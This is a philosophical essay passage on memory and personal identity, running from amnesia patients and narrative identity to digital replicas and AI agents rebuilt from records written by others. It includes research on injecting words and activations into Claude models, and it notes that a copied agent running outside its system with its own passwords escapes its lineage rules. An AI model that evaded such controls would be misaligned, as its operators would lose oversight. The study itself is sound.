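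Thomas Reid claimed that nobody could remember something without being convinced that they existed when it happened, and R.B. looks like a counterexample. Klein and Nichols also say that the sense of being the same person is a by-product of how memory for events happens to work, but they leave open how far that sense is good evidence of identity.

Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, thinks they have misdescribed the case. R.B. said that remembering MIT felt like imagining, as if he were re-running something his parents had told him about their own college days. When he said the beach scene was "not my memory", he may have meant that it did not seem to be *his*, or that it did not seem to be a *memory*. Roache thinks his other remarks fit the second reading better. If so, his case doesn't show that the sense of ownership alone can disappear from an otherwise ordinary memory.

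Roache also argues that memories could not always be like R.B.'s. Remembering an event normally lets people know that it happened without having to work it out. If memories never felt like memories, people would have to infer from other evidence which of their mental pictures were true, and we could no longer properly call those pictures memories.

R.B.'s remark about walking seems to favour Klein and Nichols, because it concerns a person he did not identify with rather than the quality of a mental picture. But Roache could reply that someone whose memories of walking felt imaginary would also feel no loss. One patient's reports probably cannot settle the matter, since he had no reason to choose his words with this distinction in mind.

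On either reading, a memory can have the right origin and still not feel like one's own. Martin and Deutscher would presumably say that R.B. was remembering, as they said of the painter who thought he was inventing a scene he had actually seen as a child. If Ines had kept a trace of Monday but had R.B.'s injury, she could picture the seller's green coat and remember the deal better than any notebook could record it, yet feel that another woman had bargained with him.

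### When a supplied memory feels like one's own

A memory can also feel like one's own when it came from someone else. Roache quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. He could picture his father with a pump and his brothers with buckets of water, and would have sworn to it in court. His brother Michael then told him that the two of them had been away at the time. Sacks had built the scene from a vivid letter by another brother, David.

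Unlike a memory produced by an accurate forgery, Sacks's memory was wrong about his own part in the event, because he was not there. If the letter had described a bomb he had seen and completely forgotten, he would have been right about his own part too, and Michael would have had no reason to correct him.

Klein and Nichols mention a patient for whom supplied memories did not come to feel like his own. Donald Stuss and Antonio Guzman reported in 1988 that this man had lost his memories of most of his past and relearned his personal history from other people. The relearned events seemed to him more like stories they had told him.

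| Memory | Did it come from the person's own experience of the event? | Did it feel like their own memory? |
|---|---|---|
| R.B.'s older memories, soon after the injury | Yes | No |
| The same memories about eight months later | Yes | Yes |
| The amnesic patient's relearned history | No | No |
| Sacks's memory of the bomb | No | Yes |

At breakfast Ines is like the amnesic patient, and by the afternoon she is like Sacks, except that she really was at the deal. Roache explains that time makes such a change more likely because people forget both that they read a description and that it took mental effort to imagine it. Remembering that effort would help them tell the picture from a memory. In experiments with misleading information, people are more likely to claim to remember it after a longer delay.

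Schechtman suggests that vivid images, and the impression of seeing an event from the inside, may themselves lead people to conclude they experienced it first-hand. If so, a page of detail about the bargaining would be more likely than one line about crates to feel like Ines's own memory, whoever wrote it. But the feeling wouldn't prove that she remembered the deal because, as Bernecker argues, fantasies can feel familiar too.

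### Moving a memory into another mind

Schechtman argued in a 1990 paper that we cannot separate a memory's content from whose memory it is. In Parfit's example, surgeons give Jane a copy of Paul's memory of lightning in Venice. Paul's memory probably has many connections to the rest of his life. It might include the friend beside him, whom Jane has never met, and his relief that the storm had interrupted their quarrel.

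Philosophy of Play's *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, describes the difficulty. If the surgeons leave these connections behind, Jane gets an arbitrary image without what made the memory relevant to Paul's identity. If they copy everything, she seems to remember quarrelling with a friend she never had, which is a delusion. We could avoid calling it a delusion only by assuming that Jane is Paul, which the memory was supposed to help establish.

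Bernecker calls Schechtman's view constitutive holism, because it makes a memory's content depend partly on its place among the person's other mental states. He prefers content externalism, the view that the content of many thoughts depends at least partly on things outside the thinker's nervous system. For example, what someone means by "water" may depend on which substance was around them when they learned the word, or on how experts in their community use it. This suggests that Jane's memory is about the lightning in Venice because of what Paul saw there, which stays the same when the trace is moved.

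This reply is not enough by itself, because externalism and holism could both be true. A memory's content could depend partly on the outside world and partly on the rest of the person's psychology. Externalism explains how Jane's memory could still be about that lightning, but it doesn't show that she would also get Paul's relief, or that the relief would make sense in her life.

Bernecker also appeals to R.B. The memories that R.B. did not own were of experiences, the kind that theories of identity rely on, and they had apparently kept their content. Bernecker thinks this casts doubt on Schechtman's argument, though he doesn't think it proves his own. The doubt seems smaller than he suggests, because R.B.'s memories never left the mind that had formed them. R.B. still knew who was with him on the beach and how that day fitted into his childhood, so his case does not test what would happen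 to a memory without that related knowledge.

Klein and Nichols use the case more narrowly, arguing that R.B.'s memories were accurate, and so not delusions, and that the memories did not presuppose that he was the child on the beach. He seems to have regarded that child as a separate person. Schechtman's account might even imply that the two really were separate people, since it requires people to take their mental states to be their own.

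A written line largely avoids the problem of lost content because it has little content to lose. While watching the deal, the witness may have worried about carrying 40 crates to the back room. He left that out, so Ines won't mistake his worry for hers. But Schechtman thinks a memory stripped of most of its content no longer contains what matters for identity. If she is right, the line Ines wrote herself doesn't contain it either, since it leaves out her reasons for agreeing and whatever she felt about the deal.

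### Fitting an entry into a life story

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman argues that a person's actions and experiences are their own because the person lives them as part of a self-narrative. Most of this narrative stays implicit, but it must meet two conditions. The person must be able to explain, when it matters, why they acted as they did and how the parts of their life fit together. The narrative must also be consistent with basic facts about the world and other people.

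A true story told by somebody else can pass both tests. Suppose other pages in the notebook mention a festival at the weekend, when the shop usually sells twice as much. Ines can then explain why she would have agreed to 40 crates, and that explanation is just as good whether she or the witness wrote the line. The prankster's line passes too, because the tests concern how an entry fits with the facts and the rest of her life, not how it got into the notebook.

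The disguise does count slightly against the forgeries. When Ines reads the witness's line, she adds to her story that she agreed to take the crates, which is true, and that she wrote this down herself on Monday, which is false. If the witness had signed his name, she would have learned about the deal without making that mistake. One such mistake would hardly matter, but someone whose whole notebook was written by others would be badly wrong in thinking she had kept a diary all her life.

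Someone who tests a memory for coherence may also prefer a familiar falsehood to a surprising truth. Philosophy of Play gives the example of someone who takes pride in being orderly and cannot square this with a memory of leaving their keys on the kitchen counter. If Ines thinks of herself as a cautious buyer, she may doubt a true line about 40 crates and readily accept a false one about ten. Harrelson (2016) argues in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* that the stories people tell about themselves are revisionary and biased. The witness has less reason to flatter Ines, and so might do better than she would on the factual test.

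R.B.'s case is a problem for the view that passing these tests is enough to make a past feel like one's own. He said he had never intellectually doubted that the scenes were part of his life, perhaps because they fitted a continuous pattern leading up to the present. But knowing this did not bring back the feeling that they were his. A narrative theorist could say that his past was his because he could place it in his story, or that it was not fully his until he also felt it to be. Ines can make Monday her own at breakfast if placing it in her story is enough, but she may have to wait until the afternoon if she must also feel that it is hers.

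### Borrowing feeling from the past

In her 2024 paper, Schechtman thinks that theories of psychological continuity leave out the deep connection people feel with their past and future, which comes partly from what she calls borrowing affect. A tired professor gets through the end of term by looking forward to a holiday she has booked. A used-car salesman whose manager is shouting at him remembers that he once won his town its first championship, and feels less small.

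Schechtman compares anticipation to a payday loan and memory to savings that a person draws on. In both cases the person treats the feeling as already theirs, so they are vulnerable if they have the facts wrong. The salesman can misremember the team's shirts without harm, but he may be crushed if he finds out that his part in the win was trivial. Someone who cheers themselves up by daydreaming about a holiday they never expect to take runs no such risk. Schechtman calls tying one's fortunes to a past or future person in this way "strong identification".

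R.B.'s attitude to walking looks like what happens when strong identification fails. He knew he had once walked easily, but he could not regret losing the ability as a loss of his own. This was something of a mercy for him, but it presumably also kept him from taking any comfort in the day at the beach.

Suppose the notebook also says that Ines talked the seller down by a third, and she cheers herself up on a bad day by picturing it. Schechtman's account seems to allow this, since it covers imagining as well as remembering. Ines is proud of something she really did, whoever wrote the entry. Similarly, if a forged bank statement showed the right balance, the money would still be in the account, even if the forger had guessed the figure. So the lucky invention would also let her take pride in what she did.

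But identifying with Monday's buyer does not make Ines the buyer. Schechtman accepts that a person could identify just as strongly with William the Conqueror. She answers that strong identification is only one part of personal identity, and that shared social practices limit whom people can rightly identify with. As things are, those practices follow human bodies. A court can prosecute someone for a crime they have forgotten, and bonds someone bought long ago are still theirs even if they don't recall buying them. Children learn to think of themselves as living one human life, and they need to do so to become people who can answer for what they did.

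This gives the right result for the strangers who wake up beside copies of Ines's notebook. They may feel as proud of the bargain as she does, but they are different human beings, taking pride in what someone else did.

### Relatives who keep the story

Other people often contribute openly to a person's sense of who they are. Lindemann (2009), in *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia*, defines an identity as a representation of a self, made up of many stories about the person's important acts, experiences, relationships and commitments. Some are the person's own, and many come from others. Families start telling these stories before a child is born, and young children first learn who they are from what their relatives say, so on this account everyone's identity begins with third-party entries.

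Lindemann says that people "hold" someone in their identity when they treat the person according to these stories. Familiar objects and places can help too. People need this most when they cannot hold on to their identities themselves, as in dementia. Lindemann tells of a grandmother who used to wear long red fingernails and no longer understands that she is in a nursing home. Her granddaughter paints her nails red again, and her son plays his guitar for her. She in turn strokes her son's head as she always did, while running together several names for him. Lindemann calls this holding him clumsily, and thinks it has great moral worth.

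Holding someone in an identity well almost always requires true stories about them. A mother cannot hold her son in the identity of a doctor if he has never trained or seen a patient. The stories must also be in proportion, since telling one lie does not make a colleague a liar. They should usually leave the person room to change as well, so parents who accurately describe their teenager as a slob should allow that he may reform.

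Checking a notebook line by line does not show whether it meets the requirement of proportion. Suppose Ines made 200 deals last year and lost money on ten. If a colleague filled her notebook with only those ten, every forged entry would be accurate, but she would wake up each morning believing that she was bad at her job. Ines could mislead herself in the same way if she wrote only when she was upset.

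Forgery does make a bad selection harder to correct. Lindemann says children who grow up with damaging family stories may later contest and repair them. To do that, they have to recognise the story as somebody else's version. If the colleague had signed the ten entries, Ines might suspect a grudge and ask about the other 190 deals. Because she thinks she chose the entries herself, she doesn't see them as somebody else's version that she could contest.

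Supplied stories can also restore a sense of who one is when a person has temporarily lost it. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) reports the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that memories and narratives on digital devices can support this sense during depression, when it may be out of reach. A friend's reminder might do the same. Its value would depend less on whether the person had written it than on whether it was true and in proportion, and whether they could accept it.

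### The same individual, or a character of one's own

"Who am I?" can be a question about numerical identity, as when a court asks whether the woman in the dock is the one who signed a contract. It can also be about character and history, as when somebody asks whether a job or a belief is really *them*. In 1990, Schechtman called the first a question of reidentification and the second a question of self-knowledge. The families Lindemann describes mostly help with self-knowledge, and they rarely doubt which human being is in the bed.

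Patients can lose much of their history and still know their character. Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recall any event from his life after a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen. He had forgotten the year of his birth and the names of his childhood friends. Yet when researchers twice asked him to rate his personality traits, his answers were consistent and agreed with how others, including his daughter, saw him.

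Klein takes such cases as evidence that knowing one's traits can support a sense of continuing over time. But in their joint paper from the same year, Klein and Nichols say that D.B. was unaware of having a past, and conclude that knowing one's traits is not enough for a sense of identity across time. A person might therefore be able to say accurately what they are like without any sense of having been like that before. If D.B. had also lost the knowledge of his traits, his daughter could have told him that he was stubborn or kind, but this would not have made him the man who had raised her, because he already was.

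Critics object that narrative views succeed only as answers to the question about character. Olson and Karsten Witt argue that narrative accounts of persistence have troubling consequences about when our lives begin and end, lead to inconsistencies, and involve backwards causation. They think the problems can be solved, but only by changing the account. Ines's case illustrates the backwards causation. If she is Monday's buyer because she puts Monday into her story on Tuesday, then whether Monday's buyer survived the night depends on whether somebody opens a notebook the next morning.

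One reply is to accept that feeling a memory is one's own and being the same person play different roles. Schechtman says that mental time travel with strong identification cannot by itself settle whether two people at different times are numerically identical. It explains why being the same person matters to us, which a bare fact about bodies might not. This seems right about pride and regret, but some practices need much less than identification. *Concerning Marya Schechtman's Narrative Account* (Simuja, 2021) gives paying people for their work as an example of a practice that depends on identity over time. If the shop owes Ines wages for Monday, it should pay her whether or not she feels that Monday's work was hers.

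In *Getting the Story Right*, Schroer and Schroer offer a narrative account that is also reductionist, meaning that it explains personal identity in terms of other facts, as Parfit's theory does. Narratives would then help answer the question about sameness as well. One attraction of the account is that it includes people's active interpretation of their own lives, which critics say mere psychological continuity leaves out. But if a story is to unite the parts of one person's life, we still need to know whose life it is true of.

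Suppose a nursing home mixes up two residents with dementia, and a family spends months telling the wrong man about their father. They describe the father truthfully and in proportion, and the man comes to feel that the memories are his. He may also become calmer and take on some of the father's habits. By Lindemann's requirement of truth, the family is holding him wrongly, because the stories are not true of *him*. To discover this, the family would have to find out which man he is, and they could not learn that from the stories or from his feeling that the memories are his.

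## People and AI agents rebuilt from records that others wrote

The man in the nursing home had a life before the family told him anything, so their stories about him could be wrong. Suppose instead that nothing of Ines is left, not even her brain, and engineers build a new person from her notebook and whatever other people have kept or can recall. This new person has no earlier life for the stories to contradict, and only the records could connect her to Ines.

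### Rebuilding a person from an archive

David Chalmers, who introduced Otto with Clark, discussed such cases in 2010 and called them reconstructive uploading. Uploading means moving the processes of a person's brain onto a computer. In reconstructive uploading, the person may be long dead, and the builders work from brain scans, genetic material, recordings, the person's own writings and other people's testimony. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of the person's mind from such limited records, because the general structure of human minds limits what could fill the gaps.

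If the AI rebuilt Einstein, a pessimist would say we had at best a copy of him, and an optimist would say it was as if he had woken from a long coma. Chalmers compares this with scanning a living brain and running the copy immediately. Rebuilding someone from old scans differs mainly in the delay. People who think a person can survive as a copy even while the original lives on should therefore accept that the rebuilt Einstein is a way for him to survive too. Closest-continuer theorists can accept this because the original is gone. Anyone who rejects both views will probably see only a copy.

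Chalmers argues that if he had a twin exactly like him, a reconstruction of him would in effect also be a reconstruction of the twin, so it is hard to see how it could be him. Someone who thinks the reconstruction is him could reply that it was built from his scans, not the twin's, and so is causally connected to him. But if the two scans are identical, Chalmers finds it hard to see how using one file instead of the other could produce a different person. Accurate forgeries raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since only their history distinguishes them from the entries they imitate.

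Chalmers says that much the same options apply to other records as to scans. This seems too quick for someone who relies on the causal reply, because a scan takes its information from the person's brain, while a friend's testimony takes it from the friend's. The AI is in the accountant's position when it works out what Einstein must have thought from what he did, but it is closer to the prankster when it fills a gap with something common to most people and happens to be right. A reconstruction that got every detail right this second way would be like the duplicate of Francis Bacon that would have existed even if Bacon had not.

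However, the rebuilt Einstein depends more on the records than Ines does on the notebook. Einstein's papers would explain why the rebuilt Einstein existed and resembled him, which Bacon's papers did not do for his duplicate. So even on a theory where the notebook plays no part in making Ines who she is, an archive could still play a part in making somebody Einstein.

Other philosophers have objected to uploading in general. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that a person cannot move from one place to another without passing through the points between. Chalmers replies that a university is also an object, and it can move to another town by decree. Barry Dainton thinks survival requires a continuing stream of consciousness or the potential for one. Gradually replacing a brain could preserve this, but destroying it and building another would not. Dainton's condition seems to rule out reconstruction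 from any archive, however good, because stored papers have no potential for consciousness.

Chalmers doesn't reach a firm verdict. He thinks the status of reconstruction is unclear if there is a deep fact about survival beyond the physical and mental facts. He finds it somewhat more attractive to say there is no such fact, in which case reconstruction might be reasonably close to being as good as ordinary survival. On that view, who supplied the records would still matter, but only in the way that other connections matter. We could care more about a successor built from Einstein's letters than about one built from gossip without saying that only the first was Einstein.

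### Replicas that people have already built

People make crude replicas of particular individuals, though nobody can fully rebuild a person such as Einstein. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* uses "digital doppelgänger" for an AI program that imitates a particular person's personality, style, decisions and recall of memories as closely as possible. These programs can already chat and imitate a voice, but a convincing robot version is further off.

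*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines the public documents of 93 systems, of which 53 concern dead people and 17 concern dead pets. The rest can capture or generate a voice, likeness or personality that someone might later use to represent the dead. Replicas differ in who supplied the record. James Vlahos's Dadbot and Michael Bommer's work with the company Eternos began while the person represented was alive and taking part. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to create a replica of someone who had already died.

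Pets are the extreme case. A service can turn shared memories into messages from a dead dog, although the dog never wrote or said anything the service could use. A message such as "I loved our walks by the river" is a witness's entry written in the first person, as is everything else in the dog's record. It isn't a forgery as long as nobody thinks the dog wrote it. Shi and DiFranzo point out that several people may have cared for the same animal, and that deciding who may upload the material does not settle whose account of the animal is accepted.

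An inferred record can be accurate enough to disturb the person it describes. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes a project in which the Berlin artists' collective Laokoon obtained five years of an anonymous person's Google searches. They worked out her life from the searches and re-enacted it in a film, then contacted her and arranged for her to meet the actress who played her. She found much of the reconstruction strikingly accurate, including how she had felt at various times. She eventually stopped the meeting because her own memories were getting mixed up with the performance and she could no longer tell fact from fiction.

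Karpus and Strasser ask whether a replica could continue a person's existence. They start from Parfit's theory and accept any cause of psychological connections as the right kind. They think a replica with only a few of these connections could carry a "sliver" of someone's personhood without being that person, because the connections come in degrees. They leave open whether a replica would have to be conscious to do this. Even if it would, a chatbot could still pass a sliver on to conscious people who adopted the original person's beliefs, as a book can.

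They add that such beliefs may have to come from the original person, directly or indirectly, and that similar beliefs formed independently may not be enough. This would exclude a trait that somebody invented for Ines, even if it happened to fit her. The witness's description of her as a careful buyer is a less clear case. Her carefulness led to what he saw, so it reached the replica indirectly, but he had to interpret her behaviour to describe it.

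Other researchers judge a replica only by what it does. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates three possible meanings of the identity of an AI "personality clone": whether it behaves like a particular person, whether it behaves like some human or other, and whether it is an individual with something of its own to lose. To measure resemblance, Brunet asks how well a judge can tell the clone from the original. If the judge chooses between two options and is right in a proportion *a* of cases, the clone scores 1 − |2*a* − 1|. A judge who is right half the time does no better than chance, so the clone scores 1. If the judge is right 75 percent of the time, the clone scores 0.5.

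A score of this kind cannot depend on who wrote the record. If one clone of Ines gets the line about the crates from her and another gets the same line from the prankster, they will give the same answers about the crates. Brunet's approach allows for this, since it requires anyone who appeals to a hidden difference to explain how it would affect behaviour. But the score measures how good a likeness is, so two clones could both score 1 even though, as Williams said of Charles and Robert, they could not both be the original.

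### What an AI agent starts with

Some AI agents depend on records even more than Ines does. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes a language model from an agent built around it. The model turns an input into an output and, in its basic form, keeps nothing afterwards. The agent runs the model in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, and accumulates state as it goes.

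In many designs this state is text. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed between sessions. When a new session begins, a program puts a record of the agent's past into the model's input. Without that record, the model has its general knowledge and skills but no information about what the agent did in earlier sessions.

Ines also forgets the previous day, but she wakes with a brain that nobody else has, while an agent may have the same weights as many others. If two new sessions load the same record into the same model, neither is a closer continuer of the earlier session than the other, because nothing like Ines's brain distinguishes them.

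### Who writes an agent's past

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes soul.py, a system that keeps an agent's record in two files that users can read and edit. SOUL.md covers the agent's personality, values and style, and MEMORY.md is a log that the program adds to after each exchange. The simplest version loads both files in full. Later versions search the log for relevant entries, or have a model summarize the whole log piece by piece and combine the summaries.

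Summaries also replace text within a long conversation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems have a language model compress the older messages when a conversation reaches that limit. The summarising model has to predict which details will matter later. Menon describes agents that seem to follow a project perfectly and then, after such a compression, ask for information the user gave them an hour before.

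So several writers may contribute to one agent's record, and most of their lines resemble one of the six entries.

| Writer | What the writer does | Closest of the six entries |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Records its own action in the log | Own entry |
| A transfer program | Moves the log unchanged to another computer | Copy |
| A summarising model | Restates what the agent reported | Returned report |
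| The user | Adds a line about something the agent did in front of them | Witness's entry |
| A model that looks for patterns | Works out from its results what the agent must have done | Inference |
| A summarising model that makes something up | Adds a detail that was not in the messages but happens to be true | Lucky invention |
| The designer | Writes instructions about the agent's character | None |

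The third row depends on what we count as the agent. The summarising model may have the same weights as the agent and differ only in its instructions. If the agent is the model, the summary is the agent's own entry, but if the agent is the whole arrangement of files and instructions, the summary may be somebody else's account of what the agent said.

The accountant had to get the number of crates right, but most of the designer's text is not about the past. A line like "I answer briefly" can become true because the agent loads it and complies. If the designer gave a new agent the line "I have answered briefly for years", it would be false however well the agent complied.

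Records can also pass between agents. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose identity rests on several kinds of stored memory, notes, skills, plans, relationships and background maintenance routines. The agent saves and scores records of how it carried out past tasks, then recalls the useful ones later. The design allows these records to be passed to a new agent, which is then like Jane with Paul's memory of Venice. The record "I fixed the database by restarting it" may be useful to the new agent and true of the first, but it is false of the new agent unless receiving the record also makes it the same agent as the first.

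### Two agents and two meanings of identity

*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) studies Ada, an AI agent that works with Tanner on research. At the start of every session, a program gives Ada's model a document called the Card, along with memory from earlier sessions. The Card contains a fixed statement of identity, eleven values, a description of Ada's voice, sample answers and a list of signs that something has gone wrong.

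Tanner uses "identity" to mean the ways an agent's answers differ from the model's generic ones. In one test, Tanner asked the model a question about voice and status 200 times. The first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answers varied in 55 ways when it had the Card, but were always the same when it didn't. Tanner also measured how far apart the answers to different questions were, but in a control experiment the pattern of distances was the same with and without the Card, so the pattern came from the choice of questions.

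In a session filled with varied text, the measure of drift in Ada's identity did not change up to 150,000 tokens. An earlier experiment had suggested that Ada's identity faded in long sessions, but Tanner had filled that session with the same bureaucratic passage over and over. After about 155,000 tokens, answers to a question challenging Ada's identity had gone from opening with "I" back to the model's usual "This". Tanner personally rated the quality of Ada's answers, but the counts of openings do not depend on those ratings.

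The 55 openings are good evidence that the Card affects the model's answers. They don't show that Monday's Ada and Tuesday's Ada are one agent, because a second session running at the same time with the same Card would presumably pass the same test. The result also doesn't depend on who wrote the Card, since the model would have given the same range of answers if a stranger had written the same words by chance.

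In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) treat the durable record as the agent, and the model, computer and chat application as replaceable. An agent consists of a representation of its identity, its private memory and a "body" of code, instructions and tools. They use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about consciousness or personhood.

The Enoch system moves an agent to a new model or computer in stages. It stops the old copy from taking on work, saves and checks its state, connects the agent to the new model or computer, loads the state there and lets the new copy resume. In one case, an established agent kept its identity file, memory and task history while its operators replaced the computer, the chat application and the underlying system, which changed from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. In another study, the researchers moved an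 agent from Codex to a system called Muse and back five times. After a separate qualifying run, all five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a change of system.

For Zhao and Zhao, whether an agent remains the same depends on its lineage, meaning a traceable history of versions, and on its authority to continue. They do not claim that it behaves the same way after a move, and a fresh session may even give the name of the computer or the chat account when asked who it is. If somebody copies the files to two servers, both copies share a past and carry the same label, but the rules let only one act as the continuation. Enoch's designers could therefore use a rule to settle a practical version of the question Shoemaker and Parfit argued about, which was whether a person who branches survives. They note, however, that the rule cannot restrain a copy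 running outside the system with its own working passwords.

Under Enoch's rules, moving an agent must not silently reset or alter its memory, but an authorised person may repair it. If a log has lost the line about the crates and an authorised engineer puts back a true one, the agent's lineage continues, even if the engineer consulted nothing the agent had written. Adding the same line without authorisation would break the rules. Martin and Deutscher asked whether the agent's experience had produced the entry, whereas Enoch's rules require permission to make it.

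Suppose one company's assistant writes a summary of its work with a user, including the line "In May I helped plan the move to Leeds", and the user imports the summary into another company's assistant. The new assistant has somebody else's memory if the agent is the model, but the line could be true of the new assistant if the agent is the record and enough of the record came across. A short summary would not be enough for Zhao and Zhao, who also require the agent's code, its lineage and the authority to continue.

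### Reading a diary or connecting a box

Loading text into a model looks like what Ines does at breakfast. The text comes in as input, and the agent can report only what the text contains, so it would report the same thing if somebody else had written it. On this comparison, an agent that loads "I agreed to take 40 crates" is relearning the deal, even if the file is called "memory".

Agents can also be compared with Martin and Deutscher's creatures, who can remember nothing without their metal boxes. Ines is already awake when she picks up the notebook, but an agent of the kind Zhao and Zhao describe doesn't exist before it consults its record, because the record is part of what makes it that agent. In the simplest version of soul.py, the files are also present for every answer, so the agent never has to decide to look something up. The later versions search the log, so they are more like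 a diary in this respect.

Robins's re-perception test seems to favour the diary comparison, since the model has to take in the text again. But even within a session, a language model takes in each word it produces as input before producing the next. If this counts as perceiving the information again, the model can't remember its own previous sentence either, and the test no longer separates remembering from relearning.

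The answer may depend on how much of the text the model gets back. As a model processes text, it computes patterns of activity called activations, which its later answers draw on. The same text in the same model gives practically the same activations. A program that reloads a complete conversation therefore restores nearly everything the model had before the interruption, which makes a complete transcript closer to the box. A short summary in an agent's file, like Ines's notebook, restores much less, so it is closer to the diary.

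Even a complete transcript is easier to forge than the box, because anyone who can type can add a line to it. A forged line that matches a genuine one will produce the same activations. So on Martin and Deutscher's theory, an agent could remember in one session and not in another with identical activations, because only the first session's text came from what the agent had done.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

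Researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude models can tell their own words from words someone else has put in their replies (Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2025). They showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word as its reply. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or it was an accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

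In another condition, the experimenters found a pattern of activity associated with the random word, such as "bread", and added it to the model's activations while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often. It sometimes also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, and in one example it then withdrew the reason as too odd.

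The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. A control added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that interference alone was not responsible. Adding the right pattern only during the later question did not have a similar effect. The effect was significant only in a certain range of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes each word, and was strongest slightly past the middle. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, but many other Claude models showed some effect.

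In a related test, the experimenters added a pattern for some concept and asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it detected an injected thought. With one version of the question, it did so in only 18 percent of 50 trials. Claude models in ordinary use almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some of the experiments, leaving small instructions out of the prompts could substantially change performance, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models can do this in normal use.

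Lindsey reasons that to tell its own words from inserted ones, a model must estimate how likely it was to produce them. The experiment suggests that it does this partly by checking an earlier state, something like an intention, and not only by working out again what it would have said. When the experimenters supplied a state that matched an inserted word, the model accepted the word as its own. That state was manufactured, like Arnold's memory of Mars, so a model's acceptance of a word does not show that the word was its own.

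Two papers from 2026 look more closely at how models do this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a model that stores the intended topic of its answer while it processes the user's question. The researchers asked it to answer and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of the answer. They could influence the verdict by swapping the stored intention for another, even after the answer was finished. Lindsey's finding about timing came from a different intervention, so the two results need not conflict. Lindsey's control added a pattern to the later question, whereas these researchers replaced what the model had stored about the earlier one. The model apparently compares the stored intention with the text just before it gives its verdict.

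Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test for injected thoughts on large models whose weights anyone can download. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If detecting inserted words works in a similar way, a model might detect that a passage did not fit without being able to produce what it would have said instead.

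Real records contain passages longer than a single word. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which another model writes an entire, natural-sounding earlier answer that takes a chosen position. After the tested model replies, the researchers ask whether it wrote all the earlier answers attributed to it, and it may say only "me" or "not me".

All of these inserted words and answers were false records, since the model had not said them. To test accurate forgeries, researchers could let an agent complete a task, then have the agent and a second model each write a true note about it. In a new session, they would show the agent one of the notes and ask whether it was the author. If the two notes were identical, the agent could only guess, because the same text would produce the same activations. If the wording differed, the agent might do better than chance,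 but it could be recognising its own style, which the second model could learn to imitate, as the witness imitated Ines's handwriting.
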